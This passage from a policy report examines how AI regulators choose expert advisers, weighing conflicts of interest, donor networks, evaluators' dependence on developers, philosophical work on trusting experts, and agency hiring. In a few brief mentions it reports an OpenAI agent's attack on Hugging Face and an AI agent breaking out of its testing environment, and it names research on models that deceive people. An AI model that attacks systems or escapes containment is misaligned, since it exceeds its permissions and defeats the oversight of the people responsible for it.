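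The Commission has since filled all 60 places on the panel under a rule that bars members from working for AI providers, so an employment ban still leaves enough applicants for a panel of that size. This is weaker evidence that the panel could be filled under the stricter rule ICCL seems to want, which would also exclude people who have worked for a developer or received research money from one. The AI Act requires members to publish their declarations of interests, so researchers could count how many of the 60 would remain under that rule. They would then need to check whether the remaining members could still cover subjects such as model evaluation and cyberattacks, and whether any of them had tested a recent model from inside a developer.

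Public funding does not guarantee neutrality either. Governments want their own AI industries to succeed, as Germany showed when it led the push to exempt factory AI. An academic who has never taken money from a company, but whose laboratory depends on a national programme to promote AI, would count as independent under ICCL's test. She may still hesitate to recommend rules that the government dislikes.

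The Commission's defence of Snabe also leaves part of this objection unanswered. It said that its own staff lacked his expertise, but not that it had looked for an outsider with similar knowledge and fewer ties. Retired executives and engineering professors also know how factories use AI, though some of them hold shares too. The Commission could also have asked Snabe to give evidence for Siemens, as company representatives often do, and had someone else write the report.

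ICCL proposed something close to this for the Scientific Panel. Its fallback would let experts with conflicts of interest explain what they know on the Advisory Forum but not vote on an alert about a dangerous model. The European Medicines Agency treats its expert witnesses in much the same way. Supporters of balance and supporters of exclusion can therefore agree that a regulator should listen to people from the industry, even though they disagree about whether those people should help write its conclusions.

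## The dispute over advisers from safety organisations

A regulator that excluded everyone with ties to AI developers could still recruit from universities and safety organisations. Some safety organisations test advanced models, and their staff often see a model before the public does. Because these organisations do not sell models, they seem to offer expertise that is independent of AI companies. Critics doubt this independence, pointing out that a few rich donors pay for much of the field, that testers need developers' permission to do their work, and that many of these groups exist to warn about particular dangers.

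### Safety organisations on the Scientific Panel

Most of the Scientific Panel's 60 members are academics. The others work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society, according to the European Commission, so at most 29 members could work mainly for safety organisations. The Commission's list of members links to a PDF of their biographies and declarations of interests, but the file did not open in early December 2026. This report therefore cannot yet include a full count of members from safety organisations or a list of those who declared funding from, or work for, AI developers.

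At least six members of the panel work or have worked at safety organisations. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco announced the appointment of Mantas Mazeika, one of its research scientists, and said the panel's mandate "sits squarely within" its own aim of turning safety research into governance (CAIS, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, and Charlotte Stix has worked on governance there. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, Hjalmar Wijk has been a researcher at METR, and Jacob Hilton went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center. All of these safety organisations are non-profits or began as non-profits.

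Universities and safety organisations are hard to separate. According to the University of Cambridge, three panel members, including the chair, work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more, Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to work there. But much of the panel has a more conventional background. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers (ELLIS, 2026).

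Some people in the safety field saw the panel as an opportunity. *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, a post on a forum that many safety researchers read, encouraged readers to apply. It noted that the work was part-time and members could continue their own research as long as it was not for model providers.

Even with 29 members, safety organisations could not issue a formal alert about a model on their own, which takes 31. They could authorise a request for a company's documents, which takes 20. If the true number is closer to six, their influence will come mainly from what they know. Someone who has already tested a developer's models is an obvious choice for rapporteur, a role that can bring access to the developer's internal documents.

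### The same donors across the field

Twelve organisations that test or study AI models belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which argues that developers should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the members' funding and staff and concluded that many members fail that standard. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities pay for evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, had been a policy adviser at OpenAI, a fellow at a donor-funded university centre and a programme director at a charity that funds AI safety work.

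Much of the money comes from donors connected with *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with charity. Many of its members think advanced AI could kill everyone. The movement's largest funder in this field has been Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance it. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, it was also an early backer of OpenAI.

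Open Philanthropy also funds organisations that report on AI regulation or argue about it. It has given grants to IFP, the think tank that estimated the cost of a larger CAISI, and to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer, the source of several of the staffing figures for the AI Office and AISI. Those figures may well be right, but Transformer shares a donor with many of the safety organisations it covers.

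Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected oil companies. He also quotes METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". His map shows where the money and the people went, but not whether any evaluator softened a finding. He says he is concerned more about the structure and public trust in it than about anybody's intentions.

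The United Nations has had to answer similar criticism. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

A donor can influence a field through its choice of what to fund, without asking anyone to change a result. If the largest funder worries most about engineered pandemics, more young researchers will learn to test models for biology than for bias in hiring, and a regulator that recruits the best testers will get a panel that is strong on pandemics. Company funding can shape universities in the same way. The Scientific Panel's early agenda covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as critics of donor influence would expect, but it also includes manipulation and what the European Commission calls "socio-technical risks".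 The agenda is weak evidence of donors' influence because looking for systemic risks is part of the panel's job under the AI Act.

### Fellows in Congress and the federal agencies

The best-known attack on donor-funded advisers came in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had largely created the year before. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements, which give the host an extra member of staff at little or no cost.

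Fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which both play important roles in writing AI law, according to an extract from the story in The Living Library. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder had an interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that he described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".

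Stretton describes a foundation as if it were an AI company. Open Philanthropy had donated to OpenAI when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit, so the foundation did not own shares that a favourable law could make more valuable. Fortune (2023) wrote that the network was "covertly wielding influence", but Open Philanthropy published its grants and Horizon published a list of its fellows. However, few constituents of a senator with a fellow in the office would have thought to check these records.

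Horizon's supporters say that Congress struggles to keep up with technology and needs people who understand it. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and was recommending Horizon to them, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This suggests that fellows were not using the programme to get jobs in the industry. But a critic could respond that a donor who wants lasting influence would also be pleased to see fellows stay.

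The fellows could have an effect without persuading anybody. A senator who worried equally about AI-designed viruses and AI in hiring would probably get more done on viruses if she had a free expert on viruses but none on hiring. Hall and Deardorff described lobbyists' free labour as having a similar effect.

In December 2023 Politico reported on RAND, a large American research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had told an internal meeting in October that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. Later that month President Biden signed his executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

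Matheny's remark shows that officials used RAND's work, but heads of research institutes tend to stress their influence when talking to their own staff. RAND has advised the American government since the 1940s and gets most of its income from the government, so officials would probably have consulted it without the grant. The grant may have had more effect on which questions RAND's researchers had time to study.

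President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a link to effective altruism has since become a handicap in Washington. Burns's removal from CAISI is one sign of this. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives now think existing safety and testing groups are too close to the leading AI companies. Safety researchers reply that their field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked for developers are well placed to test models.

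### What the donors could gain or lose

The main defence of safety organisations is that a foundation that pays for a safety researcher makes no money if the regulator adopts stricter tests, whereas a company that lends the regulator an engineer saves money if the engineer recommends cheaper ones. Safety organisations also do work that a regulator with few technical staff cannot do. METR, for instance, investigated the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, and says it takes no funding from the leading developers.

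But some donors do have money at stake. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were personal donations without conditions, and none of the money came from the companies themselves. Employees of AI developers usually own shares in their employer, so many of these donors would probably lose money if a damaging report lowered Anthropic's value. Transluce would lose almost a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving.

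Transluce has unusually detailed safeguards. It refuses money that would give a donor control over its findings, and it does not let staff evaluate a developer in which they or their spouses have a significant financial interest. When it publishes findings about a model, it discloses any funding from that developer, its immediate competitors or their employees. It had done no paid evaluations when it last updated this policy in November 2026.

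Even so, the 38% figure may be too low, because Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if she worked there when she gave the money. Somebody who left Anthropic last year and kept her shares would not count, and neither would an outside investor. Bak-Coleman (2026) says in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for its members has a similar gap, because donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that the standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

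The bias from a donor's shares is as hard to balance as the bias from an evaluator's past contract, because it could go in either direction. An investor in Anthropic might want lenient tests for everyone, or strict ones that a smaller competitor could not afford.

### Access that a developer can take away

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR much the same access that its own employees have. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and office space and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings because, the company argues, some information could help criminals or competitors.

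The arrangement gives METR evidence that hardly any regulator has. But Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. SE Gyges (2026) raised this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive first proposed the arrangement. An evaluator who writes a harsh report might not get to see the next model, and without access to new models would soon have little to offer a regulator. Bak-Coleman points out that no rule of the AI Evaluator Forum can remove this pressure.

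According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial part of that test, but a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment depends on it operationally. Anthropic does have some reason to keep METR on after a critical report, because it has announced the arrangement publicly and would embarrass itself by ending it.

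Advisers from safety organisations can also have personal ties to AI companies, which do not appear in financial accounts. SE Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who had advised the British taskforce and worked at CAISI. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation ended.

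The AI Office is developing its own test of independence for evaluators hired by developers. In July 2026 it held a workshop on a plan to score these evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence", according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations commented on the plan. The Office had invited organisations partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them were probably helping to write the criteria by which the Office will judge them.

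The published summary covers influence from the developer and does not mention donors. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the scores also will not apply to the Scientific Panel or to independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Experts appointed this way would get access through the Commission's legal powers instead of the developer's goodwill, so the developer could not punish them by ending that access. They might still hesitate if their organisation relied on the same company for its other work. CAISI and AISI cannot offer evaluators even this protection because they need the developer's consent themselves.

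### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

A safety researcher can also have a direct financial interest in regulation if she owns part of a company that would help others comply with it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was accused of this in 2024. The centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and hire outside auditors. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that makes tools for finding risks in AI models, and it launched publicly that July while the legislature was debating the bill.

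Pirate Wires, a technology newsletter, called Gray Swan "an AI safety compliance company" and said that Hendrycks might have a significant conflict of interest. The newsletter's founder, Mike Solana, was himself an executive at a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI, which opposed the bill. The accusation could still be right, because developers would have needed more testing under the bill, and a company selling testing tools could have benefited.

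Gray Swan replied that it was not an auditing company and would not become one, and that its business model did not depend on the bill. But a developer that faced an outside audit might buy tools to find its model's weaknesses first. The company also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay as an unpaid adviser. The governor vetoed the bill that September, according to Fortune (2024).

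After giving up his shares, Hendrycks would no longer make money if the bill increased Gray Swan's sales. He went further than Snabe, who left C3.ai's board temporarily and kept his shares. But Hendrycks acted only after the criticism, when the centre had already been working on the bill for months, and he stayed connected to the company and its founders as an adviser. Giving up the stake suggests that he supported the bill for other reasons, but it doesn't prove that the stake never affected which provisions he favoured.

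Hendrycks took similar care as a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's company. He told Time that he owned no shares in it and received a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. The Scientific Panel's ban on employees of AI providers could still have kept him off the panel, because it sets no minimum salary. Mazeika, who works for Hendrycks, would not have been affected, because the ban does not cover members whose boss advises a provider.

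### Whether a conviction is a conflict of interest

Hendrycks could give up his shares in Gray Swan, but he couldn't simply give up his belief that AI might cause human extinction. Medical researchers have argued for years about whether a person's beliefs can count as a conflict of interest. By 2016, 57% of a set of leading clinical journals required authors to disclose at least one kind of "non-financial conflict of interest", according to a study cited in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016).

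Bero and Grundy thought this was a mistake. They cited substantial evidence that company money biases medical research at every stage, and warned that attention to beliefs and experience "can divert attention" from this bias. They wanted strict rules for money and other methods for dealing with beliefs, since researchers can refuse a company's money but can't do research without beliefs. Applied to AI, their argument is a reason not to treat a researcher's fear of dangerous models as equivalent to an executive's shares, because the executive's conflict of interest no longer stands out if everyone has one.

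Other writers think the distinction is too lenient towards people with strong convictions. Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth, three Australian ethicists, replied in 2018 that financial and non-financial conflicts hardly differ in principle or in practice and are often entangled. A scientist who has built a career on a theory may defend it as stubbornly as a shareholder defends a product, and the theory also brings her grants and promotion.

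Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist, had already criticised the focus on money for different reasons in three essays in the New England Journal of Medicine. She argued that a financial tie does not necessarily make a researcher biased and that prejudice against such ties discourages useful work with industry. The New Republic reported that one critic called her a "conflict of interest denialist". Her argument would help company experts as much as safety researchers, since neither group's ties prove that its advice is wrong.

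Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "conflict of interest", which covers a range of different things, as *Conflict of interest as ethical shorthand* (Grundy, Mayes and colleagues, 2020) argues. It helps an AI regulator to separate an expert's conclusions from her duties to an employer. Someone who tested ten models and decided that they were dangerous has a strong view because of what she found. A regulator that excluded her for having a strong view would be left with people who had not examined the models or had not reached a conclusion. It would do better to ask what evidence would change her mind, and to appoint other members who interpret the same tests differently.

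An employee of a safety organisation also has a job to protect. If her employer has campaigned for action against a model, she may find it awkward to vote against an alert about it, whatever she privately thinks. Some decisions would also affect her employer's income. The think tank interface recommended that the Code of Practice require outside assessments by default, partly to give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market. If the AI Office asked for advice on that proposal, a panel member from an evaluation organisation would be a tied expert and should step out of the discussion. She could still discuss whether a particular model helps amateurs make a virus, as long as neither her employer nor its main donors had a stake in the developer or its competitors.

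## The view that regulators need experts of their own

Some people think the main problem is that officials without technical training struggle to judge outside advice, and they want regulators to hire staff who can check it. An adviser with no shares, no employer in the industry and no cause to defend can still be wrong, and these officials are unlikely to notice. Conflict-of-interest rules may give them more trustworthy advisers but don't make them better at judging the advice.

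### Why an honest expert is hard to check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that a layperson can reasonably believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. An official who knows that a chemist spent three months testing a model, and that other chemists respect her work, is justified in accepting her conclusion, but this knowledge does not strengthen the case for it. If another expert produces contrary results, only the chemist's data count against them, and the official cannot assess either set of data.

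In Hardwig's account, a layperson has not done the inquiry and may be unable to do it, cannot judge how good the expert's evidence is, and sometimes cannot understand it. A lawyer at the AI Office could understand a report that a model had answered 80% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but would find it much harder to tell whether the questions covered the steps where amateurs usually fail.

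Hardwig believed that the rational course for laypeople is usually to defer to experts, because they would end up with cruder and less reliable opinions if they thought for themselves. A layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is good. She can ask other experts about the first expert, but then she depends on them too.

Hardwig accepted that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend judgement or choose on grounds that are not rational. This is a bigger problem for a regulator than for a private person, because a regulator that suspends judgement about whether a model is safe lets the launch go ahead.

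He also noticed that an expert's bias matters much more to laypeople than to other experts. Biased peers "will be found out", he wrote, because their colleagues can test their arguments. This is a good argument for regulators to hire their own specialists. A regulator with such staff could take advice from a developer's engineer at less risk, since they could spot a misleading test. It would also rely less on bans and declarations of interests.

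But no regulator could hire enough people to check everything. Even experts depend on one another. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps a combined 50 working years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team got a particular number. Hardwig wrote that he could choose where to be intellectually independent but could not be independent everywhere, and the same is true of a regulator.

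### Five ways to choose between experts who disagree

Alvin Goldman thought laypeople were not quite so helpless. His paper *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to decide which of two experts to trust.

Suppose an official at the AI Office has to decide whether to act against a new model. A virologist who tested it concludes that it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. An engineer who also tested it disagrees, because he thinks anyone could have found the answers to the virologist's questions in a textbook.

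**Their arguments.** Most of what the two experts say will be *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements whose truth only specialists can judge, but the official can still watch how the debate goes. If the engineer rebuts each piece of the virologist's evidence and the virologist can't answer the rebuttals, the engineer probably knows more about the question. Goldman was wary of giving much weight to quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than he is.

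The official could ask ten more specialists and side with the majority. Goldman objected that a guru with a thousand devoted followers is no more credible than a guru with none. The official would need to know whether the ten had looked at the evidence themselves or taken their opinions from the same person.

**Credentials and ratings.** Goldman also suggested relying on credentials, such as degrees and posts, and on "meta-experts", people who can judge other experts. The virologist's doctorate shows that he understands viruses, but not that he knows how to test what a model can do. The engineer may know how to test models but not understand viruses. Model testing is a young field with few recognised qualifications. The senior people who could rate both experts may have trained one of them.

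**Interests and biases.** This is often the easiest evidence for an official to get, because regulators ask advisers to declare their interests. Goldman cited a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the analyses sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profits. If the official knows only that the engineer used to consult for the developer and that the virologist has no ties, she should trust the virologist. She learns less if the virologist's employer campaigns against such models. Goldman worried more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders can hardly detect it. For example, researchers may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence because they all need funding.

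Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, hardly anyone could check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. An expert who warned before the summer of 2026 that an AI agent could break out of its testing environment now has one success that any official can verify, although a single correct warning could be luck.

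Track records are hardest to build for the dangers that worry regulators most. If the AI Office keeps the model off the market, nobody will use it to make a virus, whether or not the virologist was right about the danger. The official will therefore learn little about whom to trust next time.

Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He agrees that Goldman's kinds of evidence are the right things to look for, but argues that it takes expertise to use them properly. Skilled debaters can offer convincing rebuttals whether they are genuine experts or work for an industry. To judge whether scientists agree independently, people need to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other, which varies even between branches of one discipline. Levy thinks people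 can use Goldman's evidence to extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but that it helps much less if they don't know whom to trust in the first place.

An official at an AI regulator who has no technical colleagues is often in that position. She can read both experts' declarations of interests and check whether either has made accurate predictions. But she cannot determine whether the virologist's questions were too easy, which is what the experts disagree about.

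### What an adviser's word is worth

When an official cannot assess her adviser, much depends on how good the adviser is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before hearing any advice, she thinks there is a 70% chance that a model is safe. A careful adviser and a lenient one would both call a safe model "safe" 90% of the time, but the careful one would also call an unsafe model "safe" 10% of the time, and the lenient one 50% of the time.

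Imagine 100 models like this one, of which 70 are safe and 30 are not.

| | Careful adviser | Lenient adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models called "safe" | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Unsafe models called "safe" | 3 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Chance that a model called "safe" is safe | 63/66, about 95% | 63/78, about 81% |

The same word from the lenient adviser leaves a 19% chance that the model is dangerous, about four times as much as from the careful one. The general rule behind the table is Bayes' theorem, which gives the official's new confidence as

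(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × *m*),

where *m* is how often the adviser misses an unsafe model. If the official thinks that her adviser is equally likely to be careful or lenient, *m* is 0.3 and her confidence should rise to about 88%.

An honest adviser may still be lenient because his test is too short or because he does not know the best ways to draw out what a model can do. A ban on financial ties would fix neither problem. A regulator's own engineers could measure *m* directly by building models they know have a dangerous ability and counting how many the adviser's test catches.

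The calculation assumes that the official knows the error rates and has a sensible starting estimate, but a large part of her problem is that she has neither. It divides models into safe and unsafe, although a model may be safe for most users and dangerous in the hands of a few. It also leaves out the adviser's reasons and how confident the official has to be. A 5% risk might be acceptable if the worst outcome is some fraud, but not if it is an epidemic.

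### Why 60 experts may be worth about three

An official can guard against one unreliable adviser by asking more people. If a second careful adviser also calls the model safe, and the two make their mistakes independently, the official's confidence that it is safe should rise from 95% to more than 99%, but it should stay at 95% if the second adviser only repeats the first one's opinion.

Goldman proved a more general version of this. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. An expert who agrees with a colleague only 80% of the time still adds no evidence if he agrees just as often when the colleague is wrong as when the colleague is right.

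Another illustrative calculation applies the point to a group the size of the Scientific Panel. Suppose that 60 equally good experts each estimate how much a model would help an amateur, and that the official takes the average. If their errors are unrelated, the errors largely cancel out. If the experts read the same papers and use the same tests, many of them will err in the same direction. A standard statistical formula gives the number of independent estimates that would be as precise as the average of *n* related ones:

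*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With 60 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 60/18.7, or about 3.2.

At that correlation, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of experts could be worth more than 3.4. Reducing the correlation helps far more than enlarging the panel. If the correlation fell to 0.1, the same 60 people would be worth almost nine independent experts. A regulator that relies on one developer's test results might therefore learn more from a small team of its own running a different test than from dozens of extra advisers reading the same results.

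Nobody has measured the correlation on the Scientific Panel, and 0.3 is only a plausible figure. The formula also treats the members as interchangeable, although the Commission chose them to cover different subjects and only a few may know much about viruses. Nor does it account for discussion. Panel members discuss the evidence, so one person who spots a mistake can correct the other 59, or one confident person can mislead them.

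The confidentiality rules could make the members' opinions more correlated, because 57 of the 60 members have to rely on what three colleagues tell them about a company's confidential documents. Goldman thought that an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for flaws and finds none adds some evidence of her own. The 57 can check their colleagues' reasoning in this way, but they can't check the documents.

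### What hired experts would change

Goldman distinguished the problem novices face in judging experts from the easier one experts face in judging each other. A scientist can compare a colleague's claims with her own knowledge of the subject. The AI Office official could not tell whether the virologist's questions were too easy. If the Office hired a biologist, it would face the easier problem, because she could check the questions by giving them to a few students who had only a textbook.

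A regulator's own virologist would not need to be the best in Europe. Goldman also recognised a weaker kind of expert, who knows the evidence on a question and what the leading researchers make of it but may not have the right answer. Levy mentions that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from nothing. A regulator could therefore get much of the benefit from a few people in each field who can read a test report critically and repeat part of the test. The US Food and Drug Administration has both its own scientists and its advisory committees review the evidence, and it sometimes rejects a committee's advice.

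But someone has to choose whom to hire, and an office with no experts is poorly placed to do it. Goldman's answer to a similar problem was that once a novice has found a few reliable experts, they can vouch for others. This makes the first senior appointments unusually important. In the AI Office's early months, Petropoulos and Reddel made this argument about its lead scientific adviser in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They thought the adviser would strongly influence whom the Office hired, and that good researchers would not want to join without a well-qualified leader. They urged the Commission to recruit from outside because it was unlikely to employ someone so qualified already.

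### Why the AI Office hires slowly

The AI Office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser in autumn 2025, when Transformer examined its hiring, although applications had closed the previous December. The office had not yet appointed a head of its safety unit either.

Low pay is only one cause. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales leave the Office little room to improve an offer to someone it badly wants.

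According to Risto Uuk, the hiring procedure takes several months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules and donates to Transformer's publisher. His account is plausible because developers want the same people and can hire them faster.

The pool of candidates is even smaller because the Office can employ only EU citizens. It is also under pressure to spread jobs across all 27 member states. Baneth doubted that any written rule requires this and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface said that the pool of European AI talent was "very small" to begin with. Many of these people move to the United States for higher pay or prefer London, Paris or another centre of AI research to Brussels.

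These rules make the Commission more dependent on outsiders. It could appoint Americans and Canadians to the Scientific Panel but not hire them for the AI Office.

The Office has still recruited some well-qualified people. The first member of its safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. But in October 2026 Uuk reported, citing the New York Times, that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement. The same month he described Axel Voss's criticism that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing technology.

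Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to expand its enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short article on a Czech technology site. The site expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. The request is for more posts, but the Office has had trouble filling the ones it already had.

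### How the British institute hired faster

AISI began work in 2023, about a year before the AI Office, and avoided most of these obstacles. It can pay more than the ordinary civil service, and it advertises that it can hire people of "nearly all nationalities" for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so it could work like "great startups within government".

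AISI, the British institute, also set out to hire people from AI companies. According to Petropoulos and Reddel, the British and American institutes both treated their staff's experience at leading developers as a measure of success. Within three months of AISI's founding, its technical staff had more than 50 years of such experience between them. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Such recruits attract others, and Petropoulos and Reddel expected a good scientific adviser to help the AI Office in the same way.

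The AI Office could copy some of this. The Commission could shorten its hiring procedure and stop trying to balance nationalities in technical jobs, apparently without changing any law. Paying more and hiring non-EU staff would be harder, because the EU's employment rules cover all its institutions and other departments would ask for the same exceptions.

AISI's work may also be more attractive. Uuk suggested that its staff can focus entirely on advanced models because AISI is not a regulator. A researcher who enjoys testing models may not want to spend months documenting one test for a court. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025.

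### Proposals for the American centre

American proposals for hiring experts concentrate on pay and flexible contracts. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, lists the obstacles to recruiting from industry. The median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, while an ordinary federal employee's salary and bonuses together may not exceed $250,600. Recruits from industry also usually have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

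Agencies can already skip many of the usual hiring rules for AI jobs, under an authority that runs until 2028. Mahmood thinks this helps them choose among applicants but does little to attract them. He wants Congress to let the head of each agency hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal procedures and pay scales, as the Pentagon can do for other specialists. Twenty such people could make a big difference to a body as small as CAISI. But if the limit applied to the whole Commerce Department, CAISI would have to share them.

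IFP thinks CAISI could already pay its senior researchers more than the ordinary federal scale allows, under existing rules for senior scientists at NIST. It expects the centre to need most of its engineers at the start, to build tests that can then run for years with few major changes. The same engineers could later run the tests. IFP would still set aside money equal to about a tenth of CAISI's staff costs for contracts and grants, to buy specialised knowledge that the centre seldom needs.

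Mahmood's other main idea, a part-time "Tech Force Reserve", would suit CAISI less well. Reservists would keep their private jobs and serve as special government employees. He proposes trying this first at the Pentagon, where an engineer from a software company might have few conflicts. At CAISI, an engineer from OpenAI would have the same conflicts as a Tech Force manager on leave from OpenAI. Hiring is meant to reduce CAISI's need for help from people with ties to AI companies, and the reserve would supply more of that help.

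### Cost, departures and recruits from companies

The simplest objection is the cost. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, although he told a hearing in July 2026 that it would probably need close to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he had proposed the larger sum in committee but withdrew it because nobody could know exactly what the centre would need. IFP points out that its own estimate of $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, which shows that the United States could afford the centre but not that the centre would be worth the money.

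Regulators also lose staff. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to antagonise it, and one who takes such a job brings the company detailed knowledge of how the regulator works. Longer waiting periods before officials can join a company would reduce this risk but make recruitment harder still. Many of the people the AI Office plans to hire in 2027 will have to leave anyway, because their contracts are limited to six years.

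Some turnover is useful because technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. One of the physicists on the paper with 99 authors told Hardwig that he expected another group to produce considerably better results within three years. An engineer who left a developer three years ago may know little about how it trains models today. Michael Kratsios's "tours of duty" would keep a regulator's knowledge current if some permanent staff stayed to teach newcomers what their predecessors had learned.

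Recruits from developers raise the same doubts as outside advisers with ties to developers. They may still have friends at their old company and think about risk as it does. But a regulator can demand more from employees than from volunteers. It can require them to sell their shares, refuse outside pay and stay out of cases involving their former employer. An unpaid professor who advises on a few questions a year would probably refuse such terms.

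These demands also put people off. Mahmood lists having to sell shares among the main reasons technologists avoid government, and someone who joined a start-up early may have most of her wealth in it. If Congress let recruits keep their shares, CAISI could hire more technologists, but they would have the same financial conflicts as the advisers they were meant to replace. Britain's treatment of Hogarth suggests a compromise, in which recruits sell their holdings in the companies they will test and keep the rest.

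Employees are also easier for politicians to control. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the administration asked officials at the American centre in autumn 2026 to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An employee who resigned and criticised the centre in public would lose her salary, while a university professor who advises it would keep hers. A regulator that relied only on its own staff would be less open to influence from companies but more open to influence from whoever is in power.

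### Paid outside auditors

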